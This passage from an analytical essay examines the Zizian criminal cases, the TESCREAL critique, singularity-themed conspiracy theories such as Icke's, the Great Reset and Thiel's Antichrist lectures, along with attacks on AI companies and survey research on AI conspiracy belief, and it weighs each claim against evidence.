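A group that outsiders call the Zizians is a much more serious matter than the basilisk. The name comes from Jack LaSota, a computer scientist and blogger known as Ziz, whom authorities describe as the group's apparent leader. Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, calls the group a fringe offshoot of rationalism. LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and joined the rationalists there, but she turned against their institutions. In November 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest outside a retreat held by the Center for Applied Rationality, which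 had taken over the Singularity Institute's courses on rational thinking.

According to *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, an Associated Press report published in The Independent in February 2026, the Zizians appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. The report links the group to six deaths. None of the cases had gone to trial by then, so the table below lists charges rather than findings.

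| Event | Deaths | Charges | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the landlord Curtis Lind, California, 2022 | Emma Borhanian, a member of the group | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over the attack | February 2026: trial postponed several times, proceedings against Dao suspended for competency hearings |
| Shooting in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle Zajko, murder and conspiracy | Charged June 2026 |
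| Killing of Lind, California, January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder, over the killing | February 2026: awaiting trial |
| Traffic stop in Coventry, Vermont, 20 January 2025 | Border agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, a member of the group | Teresa Youngblut, murder of Maland | September 2026: lawyers still exchanging evidence |

Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Prosecutors say she got out of the car and fired at the agents without warning. In July 2026 her lawyers challenged the official account of what came before. According to NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026), agents had said they stopped the car because a database wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. The defence says the agents already knew the visa was valid, and that more than half an hour into the stop they decided to remove the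 pair by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling". This bears on how the shooting began but doesn't by itself answer the charge. Keays (2026) reports in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that in September the judge held the first hearing in over a year, complained about the slow exchange of evidence and set another hearing for 23 November.

The Pennsylvania case is circumstantial. "We don't have a smoking gun," the district attorney said in WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. Video shows two people arriving at the house, and investigators say enhanced audio picks up one of them saying "Mom". PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026) adds that shell casings from the house matched a gun fired at Zajko's home in Vermont, and that investigators say they found her list of mistakes made around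 the killing. Police have not found the gun, and prosecutors don't know who the second person was. In a 2025 letter from jail, Zajko denied any part in the deaths.

Police in Maryland arrested LaSota, Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, in February 2025 on trespassing and gun charges. The Star Tribune reported Blank's release on bail a year later. LaSota faces a federal charge of being an armed fugitive, and in November 2026 she won permission to represent herself, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026). The conservative journalist Andy Ngo, whose article *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* is openly hostile to the group, says the state case against her stopped in August and nobody has charged her over any of the killings. He links the group to eight deaths, while other reports give six.

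Seven defendants are too few to show where belief in the singularity leads. Many thousands of people have read LessWrong for years without joining anything violent, and the members of this group held several other radical beliefs, any of which might have mattered more. The circumstances of the deaths don't point to AI either. They involve a landlord who was due to testify against his alleged attackers, a daughter estranged from her parents, and a traffic stop.

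It is reasonable to draw the weaker conclusion that people who believe everyone's fate depends on the next few years can more easily persuade themselves that ordinary rules don't apply, and that a small, isolated group leaves them with nobody to challenge them. Any cause with enormous stakes carries this danger, including religious and political ones. The Zizian cases may be an example, but showing that would require evidence about motives, which the trials may not provide. Whether an intelligence explosion is possible doesn't depend on anything about the group.

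### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres treat the singularity as part of an ideology held by powerful people. Gebru is a computer scientist who used to help lead Google's work on AI ethics, and Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, they argue that companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence because of seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL.

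| Movement | Main idea | Associated people |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to go beyond human limits | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Improve people and society without limit, largely through technology and free choice | Max More |
| Singularitarianism | A singularity is coming, and people should help it go well | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | Spread intelligence through space and remake the universe | Ben Goertzel |
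| Rationalism | Learn to reason and decide better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Effective altruism | Use evidence to do the most good possible | William MacAskill |
| Longtermism | Protecting the very long future is a leading moral priority | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill |

Gebru and Torres mainly argue that the values behind the effort to build AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, which tried to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. They say that eugenicist attitudes, including racism and contempt for disabled people, remain widespread in the AGI movement. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid accountability.

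Some of the historical links are well documented. The biologist Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. In a 1996 email to the Extropians' list, Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised for the email in 2023. In a 2002 paper, he listed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, among possible threats to humanity's future. He added that other developments would probably make the issue irrelevant long before it had any effect.

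These movements have several people in common. Yudkowsky has been involved with the Extropians, the singularitarians and the rationalists. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later inspired many longtermists. Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "AGI", was for a time director of research at the Singularity Institute.

The movements helped to create the leading AI laboratories, as Gebru and Torres argue, partly through funding. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel through the 2010 Singularity Summit, and he became one of their first investors. A foundation close to effective altruism gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also supported Yudkowsky's institute, led Anthropic's first large round of funding in 2021.

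Lindsay prefers a commercial explanation for why the race continues. He notes that visions of paradise and of apocalypse both help to sell AI, and that safety rules favoured by large companies can make it harder for smaller ones to compete. Microsoft alone has since put about $13 billion into OpenAI, and wanting a share of a profitable technology is reason enough to invest. Commercial motives would explain much of the behaviour that Gebru and Torres describe, even if the people involved shared no ideology.

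Some replies came from people inside the movements. In 2023 Eli Sennesh and the sociologist James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, argued that the thesis resembles a conspiracy theory because it treats loose connections as a common plan. They also said it ignores the socialists and feminists in transhumanism's history. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), the writer Ozy Brennan objected that the label lumps together people who disagree about fundamental matters.

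That objection is strong on policy. Kurzweil wants to merge with machines, Yudkowsky wants an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to stop pursuing AGI and to build systems for defined tasks that can be properly tested, which puts them closer to Yudkowsky on this question than to most of the industry. They can answer that rival branches of a movement may still share assumptions, as rival churches do, and that fearing a godlike machine still means believing that one is possible. Globaia, which publishes a popular guide to the thesis, also stresses that the thesis is about the ideologies driving the race, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

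The link with eugenics is weakest where it relies on intellectual ancestry. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, but statisticians can use their methods without sharing their aims. Eugenic beliefs held today would be much stronger evidence of a link. Gebru and Torres give examples of such beliefs among prominent people, but these don't show that the beliefs are widespread. A survey of AI researchers' attitudes would be better evidence of that.

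### Can a religious-sounding forecast be true?

A forecast can sound like prophecy and attract people who want a prophecy, and still be correct, because what happens depends on the technology, not on the feelings of the people who predicted it. In 1945, for example, physicists successfully tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico. They called the test Trinity, and Robert Oppenheimer later said it had reminded him of a line of Hindu scripture about the destroyer of worlds.

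The resemblance is a reason to look for particular mistakes. For example, people who long to escape death might predict that the singularity will come just within their own lifetimes. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed in the early 1990s that colleagues who hoped to copy their minds into computers tended to expect this around the time they would turn seventy. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no such pattern. But they did find that over a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. That is a good reason to distrust the dates, although a desire for immortality doesn't seem to explain them.

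Lindsay thinks the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 is approximately zero, and his reasons don't depend on the comparison with religion. He argues that stories about AGI contradict themselves, since AI is supposed to bring both order and chaos, and that anything follows from a contradiction. But most of his examples are different possible outcomes or different effects of one technology, which can be consistent. His other reason comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that computers "don't give a damn". Lindsay thinks that judgement depends on caring about things, so machines can't take it over from people. This may limit what people should entrust to machines, but it is much less clear that it limits what machines can do, since, as he accepts, programs that care about nothing already beat people at chess and Go.

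A more careful version of the charge of faith appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses* in 2012. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, and two co-authors compared belief in the singularity with belief in miracles, because both concern momentous events that nobody today can observe. They found no adequate argument for the singularity from logic or evidence, and concluded that believers were relying on faith. They said explicitly that this did not rule it out. Their criticism was fairer in 2012, when there was almost nothing to measure, than it is now. People who expect an intelligence explosion can compare that belief with METR's figures on the speed of AI research, and it is useful to ask them which figures would change their minds.

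## The singularity in conspiracy narratives

Sennesh and Hughes only compared the TESCREAL thesis to a conspiracy theory. Other writers allege an actual plot, in which a hidden group is working towards the singularity to enslave or replace everyone else. These writers disagree about who the plotters are.

### A plan to merge people with machines

David Icke, a former sports presenter on British television, tells the broadest version. Since the 1990s he has claimed that reptilian beings secretly rule the world through a few families. On his 2016 speaking tour, according to The Sociable's *Down the Rabbit Hole* (2017), he called Google a "monster" and said it was working with DARPA, the American military's research agency, on a transhumanist agenda. He said the rulers would eventually turn people into robots connected to a "hive mind".

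Kurzweil suits this story because he worked at Google when he forecast that nanobots would link people's brains to the internet by 2030, as Silicon UK's *Google Futurologist* reports. Icke adds that a ruler would control people through this connection, but nothing in Kurzweil's forecast supports that.

Robin Westenra, a blogger who belongs to what he calls "the David Icke camp", repeated the story on 4 December 2026 in *The AI debate contunues* (Westenra, 2026). He rejects the view that Chinese open-source AI is good and Western companies are evil. He thinks they are all working together, with a "non-human force" behind them. Rivalry between companies and countries would normally be evidence against a common plan, but if a hidden force controls all the rivals, their rivalry is staged and can't count against the theory.

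The political scientist Michael Barkun calls a structure like this a superconspiracy, in which one distant and enormously powerful evil force controls many smaller plots. A writer can add a new technology to it without changing the rest. In May 2026 Icke added data centres. Conspiracy Unearthed's *The Emerging Machine State* describes how he linked a Georgia resident's protest against data centres and power lines to what he presented as one system of control, which included satellites, 5G, digital identity and brain implants.

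Much of that article is ordinary criticism of powerful companies. It acknowledges that patents for brain implants "do not prove malicious intent" and that no single group is secretly directing everything. But it also treats the claim that Covid vaccines contain mind-control nanotechnology as one side of a debate, on the grounds that nanotechnology exists. Doctors' use of tiny particles to deliver drugs is not evidence that anyone has put a control device in a vaccine.

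In some versions, the machine itself is the villain. The Sociable also describes the theories of Benjamin Fulford, a former *Forbes* bureau chief who blames a rogue AI in central bank computers for the financial crisis, and of Corey Goode, who says an ancient AI has already conquered whole galaxies. New Humanist describes a theory that a conscious AI already controls the internet. People who believe these stories think the machines have already taken over, so they do not see the singularity as a future event.

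### The Great Reset

The American broadcaster Alex Jones told a similar story in his 2007 film *Endgame*, where he claims that a world government will kill 80 per cent of humanity while the elite uses advanced technology to live for ever. Kurzweil hopes everyone will be able to live as long as they want, but Jones reserves this for the elite responsible for the killing.

In June 2020 the World Economic Forum, which runs the yearly meeting of politicians and business leaders in Davos, published some rather vague proposals for economic recovery from the pandemic under the name "the Great Reset". Jones and many others took it for a plan to abolish private property and freedom, and some said that the elite had staged the pandemic for this purpose. BBC Monitoring counted more than eight million interactions with the phrase on Facebook in about a year. The count includes people who were mocking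 the theory, so it doesn't show how many believed it.

Believers found their best quotations in talks by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. At Davos in 2020, he warned that anyone with enough biological knowledge, computing power and data could "hack" human beings, meaning understand them better than they understand themselves and manipulate them. In a 2022 interview, explaining why so many people feel left behind, he said that the economy of the future might not need most of the population. Short clips left out the warning and the explanation, and posts presented what remained as his programme and wrongly called him the World Economic Forum's chief adviser.

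Harari is Jewish, and the story about him follows an old antisemitic pattern in which a Jewish adviser secretly directs the world's rulers. Icke's books of the 1990s drew on the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged document about a Jewish plot for world domination, though he denies being antisemitic. Followers of the American activist Lyndon LaRouche claim that von Neumann and the mathematician Norbert Wiener developed computers to "program" the human race. Some websites add the Frankfurt School, a group of mostly Jewish social theorists, as partners in the scheme.

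The link with 5G and vaccines spread in 2020, when rumours held that Covid vaccines contained microchips controlled by 5G masts. People in Britain set fire to masts. New Humanist reports that a third of respondents to a British survey that year could not rule out a link between 5G and the virus, though they did not necessarily believe in one. Icke promoted the 5G claim that April. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online misinformation, estimated that people had watched his claims about Covid 30 million times before Facebook and YouTube removed his accounts in May.

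### The Beast and its mark

In the Book of Revelation, a beast gains power over the whole world, and a second beast gives life to its image so that the image can speak. Nobody may buy or sell without the beast's mark, the number 666. The talking image, which people have to obey, reminds some Christians of AI, and the mark reminds them of digital payments.

People have linked computers to the Beast of Revelation before. In the 1970s American evangelicals passed around a story, taken from a Christian novelist's fiction, that a giant computer in Brussels nicknamed the Beast would soon assign a number to everyone on Earth. People have also identified many different figures as the Antichrist, the final enemy of Christ, whom many readers equate with the Beast. Word on Fire's *Slouching Toward Silicon Valley* (2026) mentions claims about Barack Obama, Donald Trump and a future child of the singer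 Taylor Swift and the American footballer Travis Kelce. Because so many identifications have failed, there is little reason to trust new ones.

When Elon Musk wrote in November 2026 that the singularity had arrived, a reader of the conservative forum Free Republic responded with the verse from Revelation about the number of the Beast. The discussion under srmanuel (2026), *Welcome to the Singularity*, also contains a joke about welcoming "our new overlords" and a complaint about the Democrats, so even on this forum the biblical reading was only one of several reactions.

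This belief is not a conspiracy theory if the devil is the only plotter and the engineers don't know what they are building. It becomes one when the writer claims that people in charge of AI are knowingly preparing the Beast's rule. Both versions depart from Vinge's idea of the singularity, because he thought nobody could see past it and these readers think they already know how events will end.

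### Peter Thiel's Antichrist

Peter Thiel, the investor who once gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, uses the same parts of the Bible to accuse the opposite side. In four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, he said that people who want to restrain technology are helping the Antichrist. Reporters soon obtained recordings. Gizmodo reports that Thiel said the Antichrist would once have been an evil scientist like Dr Strangelove, but today is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone "like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) reports that he added Bostrom in the second lecture and called all three "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

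Thiel has to explain how the Antichrist could take over the whole world within a single lifetime. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘* quotes him admitting that this "sounds like medieval fantasy". He says the Antichrist would use fear, talking about Armageddon all the time and then offering "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In Thiel's account, people who are afraid of AI, climate change or nuclear war want worldwide rules. Those rules need a worldwide authority, which the Antichrist can then take over.

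In a June 2025 interview quoted by d'Ancona, Thiel called a one-world totalitarian state "another type of a bad singularity". He seems to mean a political change that nobody could reverse, which is not one of the three usual senses of the word. The people he attacks share this worry and count permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential risk.

Thiel's argument has a serious point apart from its theology, which is that governments could enforce a worldwide halt to AI only by inspecting data centres everywhere, and somebody could abuse those powers. But worldwide rules don't have to lead to a world government. Almost every country has joined the treaty against biological weapons without one forming. His use of the Bible is less convincing. The verse about peace and safety concerns people who feel secure just before a disaster and doesn't mention the Antichrist. It also fits Yudkowsky badly,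 since he tells people they are in terrible danger.

Most of this is not strictly a conspiracy theory, because the legionnaires in Lichtenberg (2026), *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, are "unwitting", and people can't secretly plot something they don't know they are doing. Thiel came closer to one in his third lecture, when he described tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as an "Antichrist-like system" and linked them to the mark of the beast. But governments adopted most of these rules openly, and he admitted that his own companies PayPal and Palantir had become partly "co-opted".

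Lichtenberg finds it too convenient that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. He also objects that the theory ends discussion, because nobody can debate the details of an AI law with someone who thinks its authors serve the Antichrist. Still, Lichtenberg accepts that Thiel's financial interest doesn't make him insincere. That interest also doesn't make his worry about world government wrong.

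The theory found an audience in conservative Christian circles. Thiel and Sam Wolfe's first essay on it was the second most popular article of 2025 in the magazine *First Things*, according to Farrow, *Corrupting the Katechon*. When Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026, the Catholic universities first associated with them denied any official involvement. National Catholic Reporter notes that an audience in Aspen laughed in June when Thiel said Pope Leo XIV was inadvertently acting as a "Chinese communist agent", because the Pope's call to regulate AI might slow down America but not China.

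That outlet also says Thiel's second essay, in July, insinuated that the late Pope Francis was an Antichrist figure. Thiel is less direct in the long extract in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026). He asks whether Benedict XVI believed this about Francis, calls the theory tempting, and argues that Benedict instead suspected the liberal theologian Hans Küng. Thiel counts Küng's work for peace between religions against him.

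### War Room and *Dark Aeon*

Steve Bannon's opposition to AI is closer to normal politics. On his daily programme *War Room*, he attacks technology companies as a new ruling class, and in 2021 he named the writer Joe Allen the programme's transhumanism editor. Allen's book *Dark Aeon* (2023), with a foreword by Bannon, presents transhumanism as a new religion whose followers want to merge people with machines. Geraci made a similar comparison in 2010, without Allen's alarm.

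Allen writes of "good people constructing a digital abomination", so he sees at least some of the builders as free of the malice that a conspiracy theory needs. His claim that merging with machines would degrade human beings could be true even if there is no secret plot.

The campaign's demands are also political. In 2025 Bannon and Allen fought a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Bannon then signed the Statement on Superintelligence, as did people who disagree with him on most other issues. Anyone can check whether companies plan to replace workers or oppose regulation, because the companies discuss both in public.

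The same programme also often discusses the Great Reset, treating public proposals as parts of a secret plan. Bannon wrote the foreword to *The Pfizer Papers* (2024), whose subtitle accuses the vaccine's maker of "crimes against humanity". Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution examined thousands of political podcast episodes and reported in 2023 that nearly a fifth of *War Room* episodes contained false or unsupported claims, the largest share of any programme she studied. Listeners therefore hear a reasonable complaint about unaccountable companies and an unsupported story about vaccines from the same people, often on the same day.

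### Are the warnings a business plan?

Another accusation, made mainly by people who like AI, is that companies, or the donors behind AI safety groups, spread fear of extinction so that governments will pass laws that keep competitors out. In October 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said large companies were creating fear because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Two years later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

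There has been a lot of lobbying. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models. Licensing could well have hurt smaller companies. That October, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, had paid for AI advisers in congressional offices through another organisation. In 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI regulation.

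But companies have also spent heavily to oppose or weaken AI regulation. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law while Altman was publicly asking for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would not have burdened small competitors, so opposing it does not fit a plan to use regulation against them. A political fund that opposes strict AI laws started in 2025 with more than $100 million, some of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. These actions are more consistent with companies seeking rules they can accept than with a joint campaign to frighten people.

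The accusation of a plot is also true only if the people giving the warnings don't believe them. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about superintelligence long before there was an AI industry to protect. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This doesn't prove that every executive is sincere today.

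The economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists is a better model. Both groups wanted American states to ban Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because they would sell more. They didn't need to conspire, and the bootleggers' profits didn't prove the Baptists wrong about alcohol. The investor Marc Andreessen, a fierce opponent of AI regulation, applied the story to AI in 2023. Used this way, it is a fair criticism of lobbying that doesn't allege a secret agreement.

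### One post, line by line

In January 2026 the WinePress, an online Christian ministry, published *Elon Musk And Sam Altman Claim 2026 Is The Year*. It is a useful example because much of its content is real.

| In the post | What is behind it | What the author changed |
|---|---|---|
| Musk and Altman both claim 2026 as the year | Musk did. Altman had written a year earlier: "near the singularity; unclear which side" | Gave Altman Musk's date and left out his doubt |
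| AI becomes "irreversible and uncontrollable" | IBM's definition of the singularity, which calls it theoretical | Put IBM's words in a headline about two men who had not used them |
| Altman predicts a "merge" between 2025 and 2027 | Apparently his 2017 essay, which reports other people's guesses of 2025 to 2075 | Turned the guesses into his prediction and removed 48 years |
| Musk says "we are summoning the demon" | His 2014 warning about AI | Listed a warning among "draconian and evil statements" |
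| Altman intends to replace "median humans" | He has used the median human as a measure of how capable an AI is | Turned a measure into an intention |

Up to this point the author has exaggerated and has called the two men evil, but has not alleged a secret. Near the end, the author asks whether the inevitable will happen this year, whether this is more hype, or whether "singularity" is "coded language" for a financial crash that ordinary people will pay for while the rich drink martinis on Jeffrey Epstein's island. The third question implies a secret plot, because if the word is a code, Musk and Altman mean something other than what they say, and only people who know the code can understand them.

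The author offers no evidence for this and doesn't have to, because it is phrased as a question. The three possibilities also contradict one another, since the singularity can't be both an approaching catastrophe and empty hype. A reader who distrusts Musk and Altman can accept whichever seems most likely and still distrust them.

According to the headline of one of the links that follow, bots now produce over half of internet traffic, which confirms the "Dead Internet Theory". In its stronger versions, the theory is that someone replaced human activity online with bots to control people. A count of bots can't show that anyone did this. Another link calls *Mercy*, a film about an AI judge, "predictive programming", a term for films that the elite supposedly uses to prepare the public for its plans. The post ends with a psalm asking God to drop burning coals on the wicked, and a request for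 donations.

One reader suggested underneath that the singularity was a big lie, useful for accusing opponents of data centres of letting China win. This resembles the theory that AI warnings are a business plan, except that here the companies exploit hope and rivalry.

Conspiracy writers generally read public statements as confessions. They treat a founder's prediction as an intention, or a founder's warning as an admission or a threat, and then attribute the intention to a group, often just called "they". This works especially well with the singularity because its supporters really do talk about merging with machines and creating gods, so the writers seldom need to invent quotations.

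Conspiracy narratives have to explain why the members of a secret plot keep announcing it. Predictive programming is one explanation, and another is that the speaker gave the plan away by mistake. Thiel's opponents also use the second explanation. The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome* describes him as "confessing Silicon Valley's sins" and revealing its plan to use religion as a weapon against democracy. But Thiel had given his own opinions, which many people in Silicon Valley don't share.

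### Attacks on AI companies and their staff

Investigators have not publicly tied any of the attacks reported against AI companies or their staff in 2025 and 2026 to these narratives. They tied the most serious attack to fear of extinction.

According to FBI agent Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's property in San Francisco at 3.37 a.m. on 10 April 2026 and set a gate on fire. At about 5 a.m., he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he would burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody reported any injuries. Police found a document on him that called for killing AI company leaders and listed names and addresses. Its second part was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". Villalobos's summary of the document mentions the danger of AI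 to humanity but no secret plan behind that danger.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which include attempted murder. His lawyer said Moreno-Gama was going through a mental health crisis and had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger of AI (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). Federal prosecutors said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. In June police were trying to identify a young woman who might have helped him and who had called his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

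The motives in other incidents are less clear or have little to do with the singularity. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers". Two days after the attack, someone fired a shot from a car near Altman's home. Police arrested two people, but nobody has confirmed a connection with Moreno-Gama, according to IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance*. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone, and police made no arrest.

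Experts disagree about what is driving people towards violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises AI safety campaigns, blames talk of extinction for radicalising vulnerable people. Those interviewed in Combs (2026), *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, blame the opposite message, that AI is coming whether people like it or not. They say this can make people desperate. Both explanations are plausible, and a person could easily hear both messages in the same interview with a company leader. But very few of the millions who hear these messages become violent, so neither message explains much by itself.

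Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bath, thinks "lone wolf" is the wrong term for such attackers, because they belong to online communities even when no organisation directs them. Moreno-Gama had posted on a chat server run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the group condemned the attack and said he was not a formal member. He had also asked on the server of another group, Stop AI, whether he could talk about violence there. According to The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*, the moderators told him he would be banned for it, and he did not come back.

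## What studies of AI conspiracy belief have measured

Icke's talks and the WinePress post don't show how many people share these beliefs, or why they do. Psychologists have only recently begun to study this. Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) knew of only one earlier study when they wrote *Suspicious of AI*. It examined how people's general tendency to suspect conspiracies related to their attitudes towards AI.

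Zhao and colleagues use the strict definition of a conspiracy theory, which requires a malicious group and a secret plot. They divide conspiracy theories about AI into those in which powerful people use AI against everyone else and those in which AI itself is the plotter.

### Suspicion and autonomy

Their first study surveyed 300 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated AI in general for intelligence, transparency, autonomy (how far it can act without human instructions) and "interdependence" (how far its interests match those of its users). They also rated ten statements about AI plots from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). The average rating was 3.17, so participants on the whole disagreed.

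Participants who considered AI more autonomous believed the statements more (r = .32), and those who thought it shared people's interests believed them less (r = −.19). Both correlations are fairly weak, since 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Perceived autonomy accounts for about a tenth of the variation in belief. Perceived intelligence (r = .09) and transparency (r = .00) had no significant relationship with belief.

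The pattern held when the researchers analysed all four perceptions together and controlled for age, gender and education. The paper prints the coefficient for autonomy in this analysis as −.317, as if autonomy reduced belief. The minus sign must be a misprint, because the 95 per cent interval runs from .202 to .433, with a midpoint of almost exactly +.317.

Surprisingly, people in this sample who rated AI as less transparent, meaning harder to understand, were not more suspicious of it. RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023) had predicted that people would turn to conspiracy theories because nobody can fully explain how AI systems reach their answers, which suggests that people who find AI hard to understand would be more suspicious of it.

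Only perceived autonomy was associated with greater suspicion, although participants who rated AI as more intelligent also tended to rate it as more autonomous (r = .42). The result for intelligence is more relevant to the singularity, because Good's argument starts from a machine that is more intelligent than people. If that idea were behind the belief in AI plots, people who rate AI as highly intelligent should be the most suspicious. People seem to worry about AI acting without their permission, regardless of how intelligent they think it is.

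This is weak evidence about superintelligence, though. With 300 participants, the true correlation for intelligence could be anywhere between about −.02 and .20. The questions were also about AI in general, and the average rating for intelligence was near the middle of the scale, so few participants can have had a vastly superhuman machine in mind. To test the singularity story properly, researchers would need to describe such a machine to some participants and a merely competent one to others.

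### The experiments

To test whether autonomy causes suspicion, which correlations can't show, Zhao and colleagues ran three experiments. Participants read about an invented AI, either a shopping assistant called ShopWise or a banking assistant called ChatBanker. The descriptions varied in whether the AI needed input from users and whether it served users' interests rather than those of the app's developers or the bank. Participants then rated five statements, such as that governments or corporations use ShopWise to collect personal information in order to control society.

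The table gives average belief on the scale from 1 to 7. The percentages show how much of the variation in belief each difference explains.

| Experiment | Needs user input → works without it | Serves users → serves the company |
|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, 400 Americans | 2.83 → 3.74 (8.6%) | 2.97 → 3.61 (3.4%) |
| ChatBanker, 400 Americans | 2.59 → 3.13 (3.2%) | 2.60 → 3.10 (2.7%) |
| ShopWise, 400 Americans and 397 Chinese | 2.73 → 3.43 (5.2%) | 2.70 → 3.45 (6.0%) |

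Both features raised suspicion every time, which is good evidence that the effects are real. The effects are small to moderate, and average suspicion never reached the neutral point of 4. Autonomy had the smallest effect for ChatBanker, probably because the description raised participants' ratings of the assistant's autonomy by only half a point, compared with almost one and a half points in the first ShopWise experiment.

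Researchers on AI risk also warn about roughly this kind of AI, one that acts by itself and doesn't share people's interests. They argue that an autonomous machine is dangerous mainly if its aims differ from people's, so autonomy should matter much more when interests conflict. In the experiments, autonomy raised suspicion about as much when the assistant served its users as when their interests conflicted, although the pattern in the last experiment differed somewhat between the two countries. Suspicion of a shopping app therefore doesn't seem to follow the same reasoning as the argument about superintelligence.

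Zhao and colleagues think both features make AI seem a threat to society, and that people then look for somebody to blame. The evidence for this step is less consistent. Perceived threat helped to explain the effect of autonomy but not of shared interests in the first ShopWise experiment, the effect of shared interests but not of autonomy in the ChatBanker experiment, and both effects in the last experiment. An analysis of the pooled data supported both links, but its printed figures show autonomy lowering belief and shared interests raising it, the opposite of what every study found. The two sets of figures were probably swapped, because adding the direct and indirect effects gives −0.20 for autonomy, close to what the separate studies found for shared interests, and 0.24 for shared interests, close to what they found for autonomy.

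Even with the reversed figures corrected, it is unclear whether people believe in a plot because they feel threatened or feel threatened because they already believe in a plot. The researchers varied the descriptions but measured the sense of threat without varying it.

### Americans and Chinese

Americans believed the statements more than Chinese participants did, but country explained only 2.5 per cent of the variation in belief. Zhao and colleagues had expected autonomy to matter more in the United States, because Americans worry more about privacy, but found no significant difference. Unexpectedly, whether ShopWise served its users or its developers explained 14.1 per cent of the variation among the Chinese participants and 1.3 per cent among the Americans. The Chinese participants may have taken the description more literally, since it also changed their view of ShopWise's interests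 far more than it changed the Americans' view.

The researchers attribute the lower belief in China to weaker concern about privacy. But about 92 per cent of the Chinese participants had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 57 per cent of the Americans, and this analysis adjusted only for age and gender, not education. Some people in China may also hesitate to accuse a government of anything in an online survey.

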